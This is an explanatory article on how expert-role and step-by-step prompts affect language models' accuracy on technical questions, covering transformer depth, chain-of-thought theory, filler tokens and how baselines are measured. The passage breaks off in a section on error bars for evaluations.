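# Expert-role and step-by-step prompts: their effect on the technical accuracy of language models

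## The two prompts and the terms needed to compare them

A prompt is the text that a person or program gives to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Users who want better answers to technical questions often add one of two stock phrases to the prompt. An expert role, also called an expert persona, tells the model that it is a specialist, as in "You are an expert in physics." A step-by-step prompt, such as "Let's think step by step", tells the model to write out its working before the answer. Researchers call this working a chain of thought (CoT), and they use the term direct answer for a reply that gives the final answer without any working before it.

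People use both phrases, often together, hoping for fewer wrong numbers. But they are requests for different things, and understanding the difference requires some knowledge of how a model writes.

### From a prompt to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words, digits and punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program then picks either the most probable token (greedy decoding) or a random one weighted by probability, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of the reply. A number such as 4,204 may therefore come out in several pieces, and each piece depends on everything before it, including what the model has just written.

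Once a model has written an intermediate result in a calculation, all later tokens can draw on it, whether it is right or wrong. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) observed in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* that the models of the time had no mechanism for correcting their own errors, so a solution that went wrong soon became unrecoverable.

The text that the model continues usually has two parts, a system prompt followed by a user prompt. The company or developer that runs the application writes the system prompt, which applies to the whole conversation and is often never seen by the user. The user types the user prompt. The model receives both as one sequence of tokens, with markers to show where each begins. An expert role can appear in either prompt, and the step-by-step instruction more often appears in the user prompt, next to the question.

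How a model responds to either phrase depends on its training. Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a large body of text. A base model continues a document, so it may follow a question with more questions, as in a worksheet. To make an instruction-tuned model, developers train the base model further on requests paired with suitable replies, and commonly on human judgements of which replies are better. The resulting model answers questions and follows instructions about form and tone.

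A reasoning model goes through another round of training, typically on problems whose answers a program can check. Developers reward correct final answers, and over many attempts the model learns to produce a long chain of thought whether or not the prompt asks for one. Many applications hide this text or show only a summary. Some models have a switch that turns the reasoning mode on or off. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) report in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* that three leading developers have removed this switch from their newest flagship models, which now reason unless the evaluator finds another way to prevent it. The two kinds of model also overlap, because many instruction-tuned models write out steps without being asked.

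### One question, four prompts

A user can ask a model this engineering question in four ways: "A pump lifts 12 litres of water per second through a height of 25 metres. Its overall efficiency is 70%. How much electrical power does it draw, in kilowatts?"

| Version | Text of the prompt | What the user asks the model to change |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | The question alone | Nothing |
| Expert role | "You are an expert in hydraulic engineering." Then the question | Whose voice the reply is in |
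| Step-by-step | The question, then "Let's think step by step." | The form of the reply: working first, answer last |
| Both | The role, the question, then the step-by-step instruction | Voice and form |

The correct answer is 4.2 kilowatts each time. Twelve litres of water have a mass of 12 kilograms, and gravitational acceleration is 9.81 m/s², so lifting the water takes 12 × 9.81 × 25 = 2,943 watts. Only 70% of the electrical power goes into lifting the water, so the pump draws 2,943 ÷ 0.70, or about 4,204 watts. Possible errors include multiplying by 0.70 instead of dividing, which gives 2.1 kilowatts, and forgetting to convert watts to kilowatts, which gives a figure a thousand times too large.

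The expert role describes the speaker, which shifts the probabilities of the words that follow. The reply may use engineering terms, or mention that friction in the pipe would raise the figure. But the role supplies nothing this calculation needs: no formula, value for gravity or reminder about units. The user has not asked for written steps, though a model may well include them because engineers' answers often do.

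With the step-by-step prompt, the user asks the model to show the mass flow, the lifting power and the division by 0.70 before the final number, without assigning it a role. A direct answer would be just "4.2 kW".

The fourth version combines both requests. If an experimenter compares it only with the plain version, any difference in accuracy could come from the role, the steps or the combination of the two. The experimenter needs to test all four versions to separate these effects.

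Nor does the plain version guarantee a direct answer. Most current chat models would write out at least part of the pump calculation unprompted.

### Accuracy, gain and the recurring benchmarks

Researchers compare prompts on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Accuracy is the share of those questions that the model answers correctly:

accuracy = 100 × (correct answers ÷ questions asked)

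The score normally depends only on the final answer, so a model gets full credit for a correct answer reached through a muddled derivation and none for a derivation that is sound until an error in the last division.

The effect of a prompt is its gain, which is the accuracy with the prompt minus the accuracy without it on the same questions, measured in percentage points. If a model answers 50% of the questions correctly without the prompt and 60% with it, the gain is 10 percentage points, even though the number of correct answers has risen by 20%. A gain can be negative, and a model that already gets 95% right cannot gain more than 5 points. An evaluator can measure the accuracy without the prompt in two ways. Asking the model for only the answer gives a requested baseline, while starting the answer for the model and cutting off its output after a few words gives a forced baseline.

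Five benchmarks come up again and again in this research:

- GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues built at OpenAI, holds 8,500 grade-school word problems, each of which takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic.
- MATH consists of harder problems from mathematics competitions, and many studies use MATH-500, a selection of 500 of them.
- MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions across 57 academic subjects.
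- MMLU-Pro is its harder successor, with questions that call for more reasoning and, according to *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026), scores that depend less on quirks of the prompt.
- BIG-Bench Hard collects 27 tasks of logic and language.

Several of these benchmarks have become too easy for the strongest models. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest observed. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks they examined. MATH-500 was among the clearest cases. The five best models, all from 2025, scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, a spread well within the estimated uncertainty. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports that the leading models now routinely exceed 90% on MMLU.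 GSM8K is easier than MATH, so the same models can hardly have more room to improve on it.

Developers seem to have acted on this. The reports on GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 include no MMLU or MATH-500 scores, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). Developers may also leave out scores because of cost or positioning.

It is less clear whether BIG-Bench Hard is saturated. Akhtar and colleagues listed it among the benchmarks that remained unsaturated despite long exposure, but warned that public leaderboards often omit the newest models.

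Saturation limits the gain that an experiment on prompts can measure. A model that answers 98.2% of MATH-500 correctly can gain at most 1.8 points from any change in wording. Large gains on such a test can come only from weaker models, or from comparisons that keep a strong model from writing its usual steps.

### Where the two instructions came from

The idea of having a model write out its working is older than the prompts that ask for it. In the GSM8K paper, Cobbe and colleagues further trained a model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on worked solutions, and it solved 20.6% of the problems. When they trained it to give only the final answer, it solved 5.2%.

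Soon afterwards Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, obtained a similar effect with no extra training. They used few-shot prompting, which puts example questions with their answers before the real question. In one of their examples, a man has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The ordinary few-shot version gave only the answer, 11, while the chain-of-thought version gave the working first: two cans of three make six balls, and 5 + 6 = 11. After eight such examples, a model tends to write out steps for the new question too.

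The main result came from PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 17.9% with ordinary examples to 56.9% with chain-of-thought examples, a gain of 39.0 points. Both prompts contained examples, so this gain measures the effect of adding the steps. Changing the wording of the steps had a smaller effect. Three annotators wrote their own versions for a weaker Google model, LaMDA 137B, and its GSM8K accuracy was between 14.3% and 17.6%, compared with 6.5% with ordinary examples.

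Wei and colleagues did not expect the method to help everywhere. Their intuition, as they called it, was that a chain of thought helps most under three conditions:

1. The task is challenging and requires reasoning in several steps.
2. The model is large.
3. The scaling curve is relatively flat, meaning that with ordinary prompts a bigger model does little better than a smaller one.

Their own figures fit the first two well. On a set of problems that need a single operation, PaLM 540B scored 94.1% with and without the steps. A GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters scored 2.4% on GSM8K with chain-of-thought examples and 4.0% with ordinary ones, and Wei and colleagues saw gains only at around 100 billion parameters. That threshold applied to the models of 2022, and Ariel and colleagues have since measured substantial gains in models of 35 billion parameters or fewer.

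A few months after the few-shot method appeared, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the worked examples and placed the now familiar sentence "Let's think step by step" at the start of the model's answer. A prompt without examples is called zero-shot. The model first wrote its reasoning. The experimenters then fed the question and the reasoning back to it with a closing phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", so that a program could extract the number.

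Most of the tests used text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3. With the step-by-step prompt, its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 10.4% to 40.7%, a gain of 30.3 points. On MultiArith, an easier set of multi-step arithmetic problems, it rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. Accuracy improved little or not at all on two other sets of simpler arithmetic problems, and it fell from 68.8% to 64.6% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The results also depended slightly on the phrase used to draw out the final answer. With a plain "The answer is", accuracy on GSM8K rose from 12.5% to 40.5%, a gain of 28.0 points.

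Kojima and colleagues also tried other sentences on MultiArith. With "Let's think" alone, the model scored 57.5%. It scored 18.8% with "Don't think. Just feel.", about the same as with no added sentence, and 15.5% with "Abrakadabra!"

The expert role, by contrast, spread more through practice than through any one experiment. From 2023, when chat assistants had just reached a mass public, lists of ready-made prompts and how-to guides included the advice to begin with "Act as an expert in" and the name of a field. Researchers started to publish tests of such roles around the same time. The 2022 experiments had already included a similar prompt, "Let's think like a detective step by step", which scored 70.3% on MultiArith, 8.4 points below "Let's think step by step". This is weak evidence about expert roles either way, because it comes from one wording on one benchmark, and the prompt told the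 model to think like a detective rather than giving it the role of one.

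## What written steps add to a model's computation

In Kojima and colleagues' tests, a step-by-step prompt almost quadrupled a model's accuracy on GSM8K, even though it supplied no facts or formulas. The standard explanation is that a model can do only a limited amount of computation before it has to produce a token.

### Layers, tokens and serial work

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a fixed stack of layers. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, and each layer updates these lists in two stages. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, then a feed-forward network processes the result. After the top layer, the model outputs a probability for each possible next token.

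Each layer of a model performs many calculations at once, but a calculation that depends on the result of another must happen in a later layer. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent calculations the model can do in sequence before it produces the next token. This limit does not increase for harder questions, so it is the same for the first digit of a long product as for the word "the".

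Writing tokens gets around this limit. Each new token is fed back in at the bottom layer, so the next pass can start from a result that took all the layers to compute. In a model with L layers, an immediate answer can use at most L layers of sequential computation, while an answer given after n written tokens can use up to (n + 1) × L. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call this the effective depth in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*.

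Written tokens also act as memory, because attention can retrieve results from them much later. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models reason internally, describes "iteration heads", parts of the attention stage that fetch the latest interim result when a model works in steps. In a counting task, such a head retrieves "Step 4" as the model produces "Step 5".

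### A multiplication with and without written steps

The product of 347 and 286 is 99,242. A model that answers directly has to write the leading digits, 99, first, although a person multiplying by hand works them out last. The three partial products are 2,082, 27,760 and 69,400. Their whole thousands (2, 27 and 69) add up to 98, and the remainders (82, 760 and 400) add up to 1,242, so one more thousand carries over. A model that misses this carry starts its answer with 98. The model may not use the schoolbook method internally, but any method has to account for this carry before the model writes the leading digits.

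With written steps, the same calculation takes five lines:

1. 347 × 6 = 2,082
2. 347 × 80 = 27,760
3. 347 × 200 = 69,400
4. 2,082 + 27,760 = 29,842
5. 29,842 + 69,400 = 99,242

Each line needs one operation on numbers that are already in the text. If 347 × 6 is still too hard, the model can split it into 300 × 6, 40 × 6 and 7 × 6.

Strong models can do several such operations without writing out steps, though not reliably. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, had models immediately evaluate arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations on whole numbers between −99 and 99. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 46.2% of them, and the older, smaller Claude Haiku 3 solved 6.1%. On a set of 907 mostly easy competition problems, Opus 4.5 scored 45.2% when it had to answer immediately and 90.6% when it could first use 12,000 tokens of reasoning.

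### What the theorems prove

Theorists have made the depth argument precise by studying what a transformer with ideal parameters could compute as its input gets longer. Without written steps, it can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which are those that parallel circuits of fixed depth can solve, however long the input. If widely believed conjectures in complexity theory hold, this class excludes some ordinary tasks, such as evaluating long nested arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations.

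Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how this changes with the number of written steps:

| Steps allowed for an input of n tokens | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more |
| Proportional to n | Anything a finite-state machine can (a device that reads symbols one by one and updates a fixed set of states) |
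| Proportional to n² | Also whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links |
| Any polynomial in n, such as n³ | Exactly the problems that a conventional computer can solve in polynomial time |

A chain of thought whose length grows logarithmically with the input is only about ten tokens long for a 1,000-token input, and Merrill and Sabharwal could not identify any concrete reasoning problem that it would help with. They also note that a polynomial number of passes through a large model would probably take too much computation to be practical.

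Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer can run any circuit of T logic gates by writing T tokens, one per gate. In their construction, attention fetches the values of each gate's inputs from the text, the feed-forward network computes the gate's output, and the model writes that output down for later gates to use.

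Feng and colleagues proved the result closest to technical calculation. A transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot directly solve arithmetic expressions or linear systems of every length unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in the input length. But a small transformer can solve them by writing out the full derivation. Five layers are enough for expressions and four for equations, and longer problems require no more layers or width.

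All three results depend on simplifications. Each assumes that the model stores numbers with limited precision, which is realistic. Merrill and Sabharwal also idealise attention and slightly modify how the model rescales numbers between layers. Li and colleagues allow a different transformer for every input length, with the circuit built into its parameters. Feng and colleagues do their arithmetic modulo a prime number, so that every value fits in one token.

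The theorems concern what a model could compute with some setting of its parameters. They do not show that training finds such a setting, or that the steps a trained model writes will be correct. They also do not show that any particular problem needs written steps, because the limits apply as problems grow without bound. A large model may have enough layers to multiply two three-digit numbers without writing steps. Feng and colleagues also say they leave open how a prompt triggers the steps.

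Experiments with small models partly fill this gap. Feng and colleagues trained transformers on a million examples per task, either with full derivations or with answers alone. Three-layer models trained on derivations reached near-perfect accuracy, while those trained on answers alone mostly stayed below 60%, even with five layers.

Li and colleagues trained models to combine long sequences of reorderings of five objects, where each step depends on the one before. Without a chain of thought, accuracy was mostly around 20%, the same as guessing one of five options. They also trained some models to predict the partial results without reading them back as input. These models got the same extra information during training as the chain-of-thought models, but only the models that wrote the results out and read them back solved the task well.

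### How errors accumulate

Longer chains also give a model more chances to go wrong. If each step is correct with probability p, if errors are independent and if any error spoils the answer, then a chain of n steps is correct with probability pⁿ:

| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |

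By this formula, if each line is right 99% of the time, the five lines of the multiplication above would give the right product 95% of the time. Writing them out is worthwhile if the model's direct answer is right less often than that. Long derivations need much higher accuracy at each step. Correct solutions to Feng and colleagues' hardest equations, which have five variables, are roughly 500 tokens long, so each token has to be right about 99.998% of the time for 99% of the solutions to contain no error.

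In practice, errors cluster within some solutions. A model that misreads one question may get every later step wrong, while its solutions to other questions contain no errors. More chains are therefore fully correct than the average accuracy per step would suggest if errors were independent.

Self-correction breaks the assumption in a more useful way. Suppose a model makes an error in 5% of steps but corrects four out of five of them before going on. Only 1% of steps then remain wrong, and the chance of getting 20 steps right rises from 36% to 82%. This works only if the check can expose the error and does not introduce new ones. For 347 × 286, the estimate 350 × 290 = 101,500 would expose an answer that is ten times too large, but not a missed carry that gives 98,242 instead of 99,242. Dividing the answer by 286 would expose the missed carry, because the result would not be 347. Repeating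 the original calculation may just repeat the mistake.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, measured how much one uncorrected error lowers accuracy. They gave models reasoning steps for GSM8K problems, with one correct step replaced by an incorrect one, and had the models answer immediately, without room to check the steps. Accuracy fell by 5 to 20 points in every model they tested. The drop was probably limited because the question and the remaining steps often contained enough information to reach the right answer.

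### Extra tokens without content

If written steps help by giving the model more computation, meaningless tokens might help too. Researchers test this by placing filler, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer. In theory, filler can provide only some of the benefit of written steps. Each dot gives the model another position at which to calculate in parallel, but a dot is the same token whatever the model has just computed, so it can't carry a result back to the bottom layer as a written step can.

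In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) built a task that suits this kind of parallel work. The model gets a list of short digit strings and has to decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. On lists of 12 strings, a four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters scored 100% with filler dots and 66%, close to chance, without them. To learn to use the dots, the model had to train on worked solutions that split the problem into separate sums of pairs. Models trained on solutions in which each step depended on earlier ones could not use the dots. Pfau and colleagues also cited earlier tests in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler on ordinary benchmarks.

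Some newer models do gain accuracy from filler text without special training. In Greenblatt's tests, counting from 1 to 300 before the answer raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45.2% to 51.0% on the competition problems. Repeating the question so that it appeared five times had almost the same effect. Both gains are about an eighth of what written reasoning added on those problems. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 gained nothing from filler on the arithmetic expressions.

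The effect can be much larger on other tasks. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found in *Reading Between the Dots* that filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on short systems of equations from 31.1% to 61.0%. When the model had to recall two facts and add them, accuracy rose only from 21.1% to 24.1%.

Brauer and colleagues also decoded intermediate values from the model's internal states. With filler dots, the values appeared in the same order through the layers as when the model answered immediately, but were spread over more positions. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. Filler therefore seems to spread the model's ordinary single pass over more positions, and it does not replace a derivation in which the model uses each written result to work out the next.

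### Faulty working in the examples

Other experiments kept the written steps in the worked examples of a few-shot prompt but made the reasoning invalid. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) tested text-davinci-002, the model that Kojima and colleagues had used, this way on 800 GSM8K problems. One example asks how many chocolates two sisters have left if they start with 32 and 42 and eat 35. The valid working adds 32 and 42 and then subtracts 35. The invalid version calculates that one sister has 10 more than the other, then uses an unexplained 6 to reach the correct answer, 39.

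| Working shown in the examples | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| None, answers only | 15.4% |
| Valid | 48.5% |
| Invalid, but about the question and in a sensible order | 39.5% |
| Numbers and wording shuffled out of order | 23.1% |
| Numbers and wording unrelated to the question | 11.0% |

Wang and colleagues emphasise that examples with invalid working preserved over 80% of the accuracy achieved with valid working. They preserved a smaller share of the gain over answers alone, 24.1 of 33.1 points (about 73%). The model did not copy the bad logic, and when it reached the right answer, its steps were almost always sound.

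Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, obtained a similar result by replacing the numbers in the examples with Greek letters, as in "α + λ = π". Google's PaLM 62B solved 10.1% of GSM8K problems when the examples gave only answers, 27.4% when they showed ordinary working and 25.7% when Greek letters replaced the numbers. When the researchers deleted the numbers instead of replacing them, the gain disappeared.

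The content of the steps still matters. The examples mainly show the model what form its reply should take, and it then does the new calculation in its own steps. An error in those steps is much more harmful than one in the examples, and in Wang and Reid's test such errors lowered scores by 5 to 20 points. Whether a model relies on all the reasoning it states is a separate question.

Later chat models depend even less on the logic of the examples. According to *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023), invalid examples barely changed the accuracy of ChatGPT and GPT-4. With reasoning models, even valid examples can cause errors. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes a model that took a method for splitting the digits 1 to 8 into two groups with similar sums and misapplied it to a question about divisibility by 22, apparently because both problems mentioned the same digits.

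### The same reasoning in more words

Wang and Reid's main experiment, from June 2026, tests whether a longer chain helps when the reasoning stays the same. They sampled many answers to each question from 25 models, then paired answers from the same model that followed the same plan, with one at least 1.5 times as long as the other. A model judged whether the plans matched, with the numbers in the answers hidden.

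Matching the plans removes a bias. Models tend to write more when a problem gives them trouble, so a simple comparison makes long answers look worse than they are. On MATH-500, the matched pairs gave these differences:

| Type of model | Accuracy of longer answers minus shorter ones, in points | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Independently trained reasoning models | −0.5 | −1.0 to 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill (smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1) | +1.9 | +1.0 to +2.7 |
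| Models not trained to reason | +0.4 | −1.6 to +2.3 |

The extra length made almost no difference to most reasoning models, but it helped some weaker models on easier problems, by 7.9 points for Mistral-7B on GSM8K. To find out why, Wang and Reid had another model label the extra text without knowing which answers were correct. Checking a result distinguished the longer answers that beat their shorter partners from those that lost, most clearly in the DeepSeek models, but restating or elaborating on a step did not. This fits the arithmetic of self-correction, since checking a step, unlike restating it, can lower a chain's error rate.

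They also ran a direct test of length on GSM8K, with six models and about 1,100 problems. Here they took the reasoning from correct solutions, wrote it out at several lengths, cut it off before the final calculation and gave it to the models to complete:

- About 19 words of working raised accuracy by 5 to 73 points over a direct answer.
- Padding those 19 words with irrelevant prose, to about 119 words, changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 points.
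- A fuller explanation of about 139 words beat the padded version by 2 to 25 points.

The models received these steps ready-made, so the first figure measures the effect of having correct working in the text, not how often a model would produce it. The comparison with padding is more informative about length, because the two versions are nearly the same length and only one explains more of the reasoning.

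The wording itself still has some effect. When Wang and Reid rewrote models' reasoning in more words while keeping the same operations, accuracy typically rose by 1 to 4 points, although many individual results were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

### What this predicts for technical questions

If written steps help mainly by carrying results forward, the gain should depend on how many results the model must carry. It should be large for a system of equations, a chain of unit conversions or a calculation like the pump example, at least when the model cannot already solve the whole problem within its layers. Questions that depend on recalling a single fact, such as the melting point of an alloy, should benefit little.

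The internal states that Brauer and colleagues decoded are consistent with this. One of their questions asks for the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. When DeepSeek V3 got such sums wrong with filler, its internal states still contained both numbers but not their sum. The model had recalled the facts but failed to combine them. A written line reading "74 + 6" would have put both numbers in the text for the model to add. A question that asked only for tungsten's number would not have required this step.

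Many technical questions require a model to recall facts, choose the right calculation and carry it out. Written steps help with the calculation more than with the recall. A model that starts with the wrong density for a fluid can do every later step correctly and still give the wrong answer.

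## How the gain from a prompt is measured

The gain from a prompt is the model's accuracy with the prompt minus its accuracy without it. For a step-by-step prompt, the second number is hard to establish, because a model may work step by step even without the instruction "Let's think step by step". If it does, the baseline already includes part of the effect, and the measured gain understates how much working step by step helps.

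Ariel and colleagues reviewed 20 published comparisons that measured the gain from chain of thought over a direct answer. The original researchers constrained the direct answer in only four. In the other 16, they asked for the final answer, showed examples with bare answers or just posed the question, and did not limit how much the model could write.

### Requested and forced baselines

To find out how much this matters, Ariel and colleagues had each model answer the same questions under three conditions: with "Let's think step by step", in the requested baseline and in the forced baseline. The two baselines used the same prompt, but in the forced one the experimenters wrote the opening of the model's answer and let the model add at most 16 tokens.

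Ariel and colleagues used a main panel of 29 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with up to 35 billion parameters each. They repeated the experiment on six larger models and on Alibaba's commercial flagship, Qwen4-Max, with its reasoning mode switched off. The questions came from GSM8K, MATH-500 (the 398 problems with numeric answers) and BIG-Bench Hard. The researchers held back a fourth benchmark, HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, until they had finished their other analyses. They ran each condition under 24 randomly drawn templates (versions of the text around the question) and averaged the results.

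Many models gave more than the bare answer they were asked for. When one Qwen model was asked for only the result of dividing 10 by 2/3, it first explained that dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its reciprocal, and its reply took 84 tokens. Ariel and colleagues call a requested answer long if it exceeds 16 tokens, the limit in the forced baseline, and w is the share of a model's requested answers that are long. The average w was 43% on both mathematics benchmarks and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K it ranged from 0% for some models to 100% for others.

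A long answer does not always contain reasoning. Ariel and colleagues used a model judge, a language model that assesses other models' output, to label 2,525 of the requested answers. It labeled 68% of the long answers on MATH-500 as containing a reasoning step, 63% on GSM8K and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard. Most of the other long answers only added text, such as a restatement of the question. At most 1% of short answers contained a reasoning step. So w is an upper limit on how often a model reasons without being asked.

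Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, found the same behaviour in a separate set of six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash. They turned the models' thinking modes off or down to the minimum, then checked the replies for visible reasoning. How much remained depended on the type of question:

| Type of question | Replies with reasoning, thinking mode off | Replies with reasoning, also told to answer directly |
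|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5% | 0.1% |
| Multiple choice | 46% | 5% |
| Open-ended mathematics | 99.7% | 62% |

The problem is therefore worst for questions where the model has to produce a number itself, which matter most here. On these questions, the stricter instruction also lowered accuracy by about 15 points in the models whose thinking mode could be fully disabled.

An expert role can distort the comparison in a similar way. If "You are an expert in physics" makes a model write out its working more often, the steps may raise accuracy, but the experimenter would credit the role. Measuring w with and without the role would show this. Adding the step-by-step prompt to both versions would largely prevent it.

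### Correcting for reasoning in the baseline

Ariel and colleagues also worked out how much the unrequested reasoning should shrink a gain. Let C be a model's accuracy with chain of thought, F its accuracy in the forced baseline and R its accuracy in the requested baseline. Suppose that long requested answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought answers and that short ones are as accurate as forced answers. Requested accuracy is then a weighted average of the two:

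R = wC + (1 − w)F

Subtracting this from C gives the gain over the requested baseline:

C − R = C − wC − (1 − w)F = (1 − w)(C − F)

The right-hand side is the corrected gain. It equals the full gain over the forced baseline when the model reasons in none of its requested answers, and zero when the model always reasons. Estimating w requires only the lengths of the answers, not an answer key.

Qwen4-Max shows how large the effect can be. On the 398 MATH-500 questions, it gave long answers to 79% of the requests for a bare answer, and chain of thought raised its accuracy by 16.0 points over the forced baseline. The formula predicts a gain over the requested baseline of (1 − 0.79) × 16.0, or about 3.4 points. The observed gain was 2.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 3.9. This gain understates how much written steps help the model, because most of its answers in the requested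 baseline already included them.

The model also answered a smaller set of 100 questions from each benchmark:

| Benchmark | w | Gain over forced baseline | Corrected gain | Gain over requested baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76% | 6.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MATH-500 | 76% | 15.0 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 39% | 16.2 | 9.9 | 8.0 |
| HotpotQA | 1% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

For HotpotQA, w counts answers longer than 64 tokens, because some of the correct answers are long names.

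The two assumptions behind the formula hold only roughly. In the main panel, 38.0% of long requested answers on MATH-500 were correct, compared with 46.9% of chain-of-thought answers and 17.7% of forced answers to the same questions. Models were also more likely to reason on harder questions, so the questions with long answers are not a random sample.

Even so, the correction was useful in mathematics. Ariel and colleagues checked which model gained more in each of the 406 possible pairs of the 29 models. On MATH-500, the forced-baseline gain ordered 84 pairs differently from the requested-baseline gain, and the correction reduced that number to 24. On GSM8K, the correction reduced it from 83 to 48.

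It failed on HotpotQA. Chain of thought adds little there (a median gain of 0.7 points), so small disturbances can reorder the models. Length is also a poor sign of reasoning on this benchmark, since only 20% of the answers longer than 16 tokens contained a reasoning step.

### The baseline can change which model gains more

Models reason unasked to very different degrees, so a change of baseline does not shift all gains equally. Two of the larger models show this on GSM8K:

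| Model | w | Forced accuracy | Requested accuracy | CoT accuracy | Gain over requested | Gain over forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.3% | 56.2% | 56.5% | 96.8% | 40.4 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 41% | 34.5% | 56.4% | 95.1% | 38.8 | 60.6 |

Mistral appears to benefit slightly more than Llama from chain of thought when the requested baseline is used, but Llama benefits 20 points more with the forced baseline. Under the requested baseline, Llama reached its accuracy largely by writing out steps, which Mistral almost never did.

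In the main panel, changing the baseline reversed the order of 20% of the pairs on GSM8K, 21% on MATH-500 and 18% on BIG-Bench Hard. Even among the 314 MATH-500 pairs whose gains were more than 5 points apart under both baselines, 50 changed order. Changing the template had much less effect. Under the same baseline, 92% to 96% of the pairs kept their order between two random templates.

Ariel and colleagues also tried four wordings of the request for a direct answer. In every model whose w varied substantially between wordings, requested accuracy rose with w, while forced accuracy stayed flat. On GSM8K, changing the wording reversed 13% of the pairs under the requested baseline and 1% under the forced one.

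They tested two more extreme requests on GSM8K. When the prompt gave no instruction about working, nearly every answer was long, and switching baselines reversed half of the pairs. When the prompt forbade working "under any circumstances", a third of the answers were still long, and switching baselines reversed 16% of the pairs.

These reversals affect published conclusions. Kojima and colleagues reported that the gain from a step-by-step prompt grows with model size. On MATH-500, Ariel and colleagues found this pattern in seven of eight model series with the requested baseline, but in only four with the forced one. On GSM8K, adding five examples with bare answers lowered accuracy by 5.7 points with the requested baseline but raised it by 2.9 points with the forced one. The examples taught the models to answer briefly, which cut w from 44% to 4%.

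### Choosing a baseline

The forced baseline also has problems, because starting a model's reply can change how it answers. On MATH-500, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one of the models in the panel, scored 50.7% when the experimenters began its reply and 36.2% when they did not. Unrequested reasoning cannot explain that difference, because the model wrote long answers to only 4% of the requests.

When Lei and colleagues began the replies of four models with "The answer is" and an open box, average accuracy on open-ended mathematics fell from 83.8% to 32.8%. They did not cut the replies short, and some models put their reasoning inside the box or gave an answer first and revised it later. Only the first boxed answer counted. The 51-point drop therefore combines the loss of written steps with the effect of an unfamiliar reply format.

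The better baseline depends on what the measurement is for. If a model will be used with a request for short answers, that request is the better baseline, because users would notice the gain over it. Measuring how much written steps contribute to a model's accuracy requires something close to the forced baseline.

Choosing models by their gains over one baseline and then using them under the other can reduce the benefit of a prompt. Ariel and colleagues simulated a team that gives chain of thought to the one-third of its models that gain most from it. When the team picked models by forced-baseline gains but then used requested answers, the gain per chosen model on MATH-500 was 13.1 points lower than when it picked them by requested-baseline gains. Multiplying each forced-baseline gain by 1 − w removed most of this loss, and 50 questions were enough to estimate w.

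Their evidence is limited because the main panel contains no model above 35 billion parameters, all four benchmarks are in English, and every prompt specified the same boxed answer format. The rewording tests covered only mathematics. The larger models show the same kind of reversal, but there are too few to establish a trend with size.

### How many questions a small gain requires

Even with a well-chosen baseline, a measured gain contains chance. A benchmark is a sample of the questions that someone could have asked, and another sample would give a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formula for this uncertainty. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is

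SE = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

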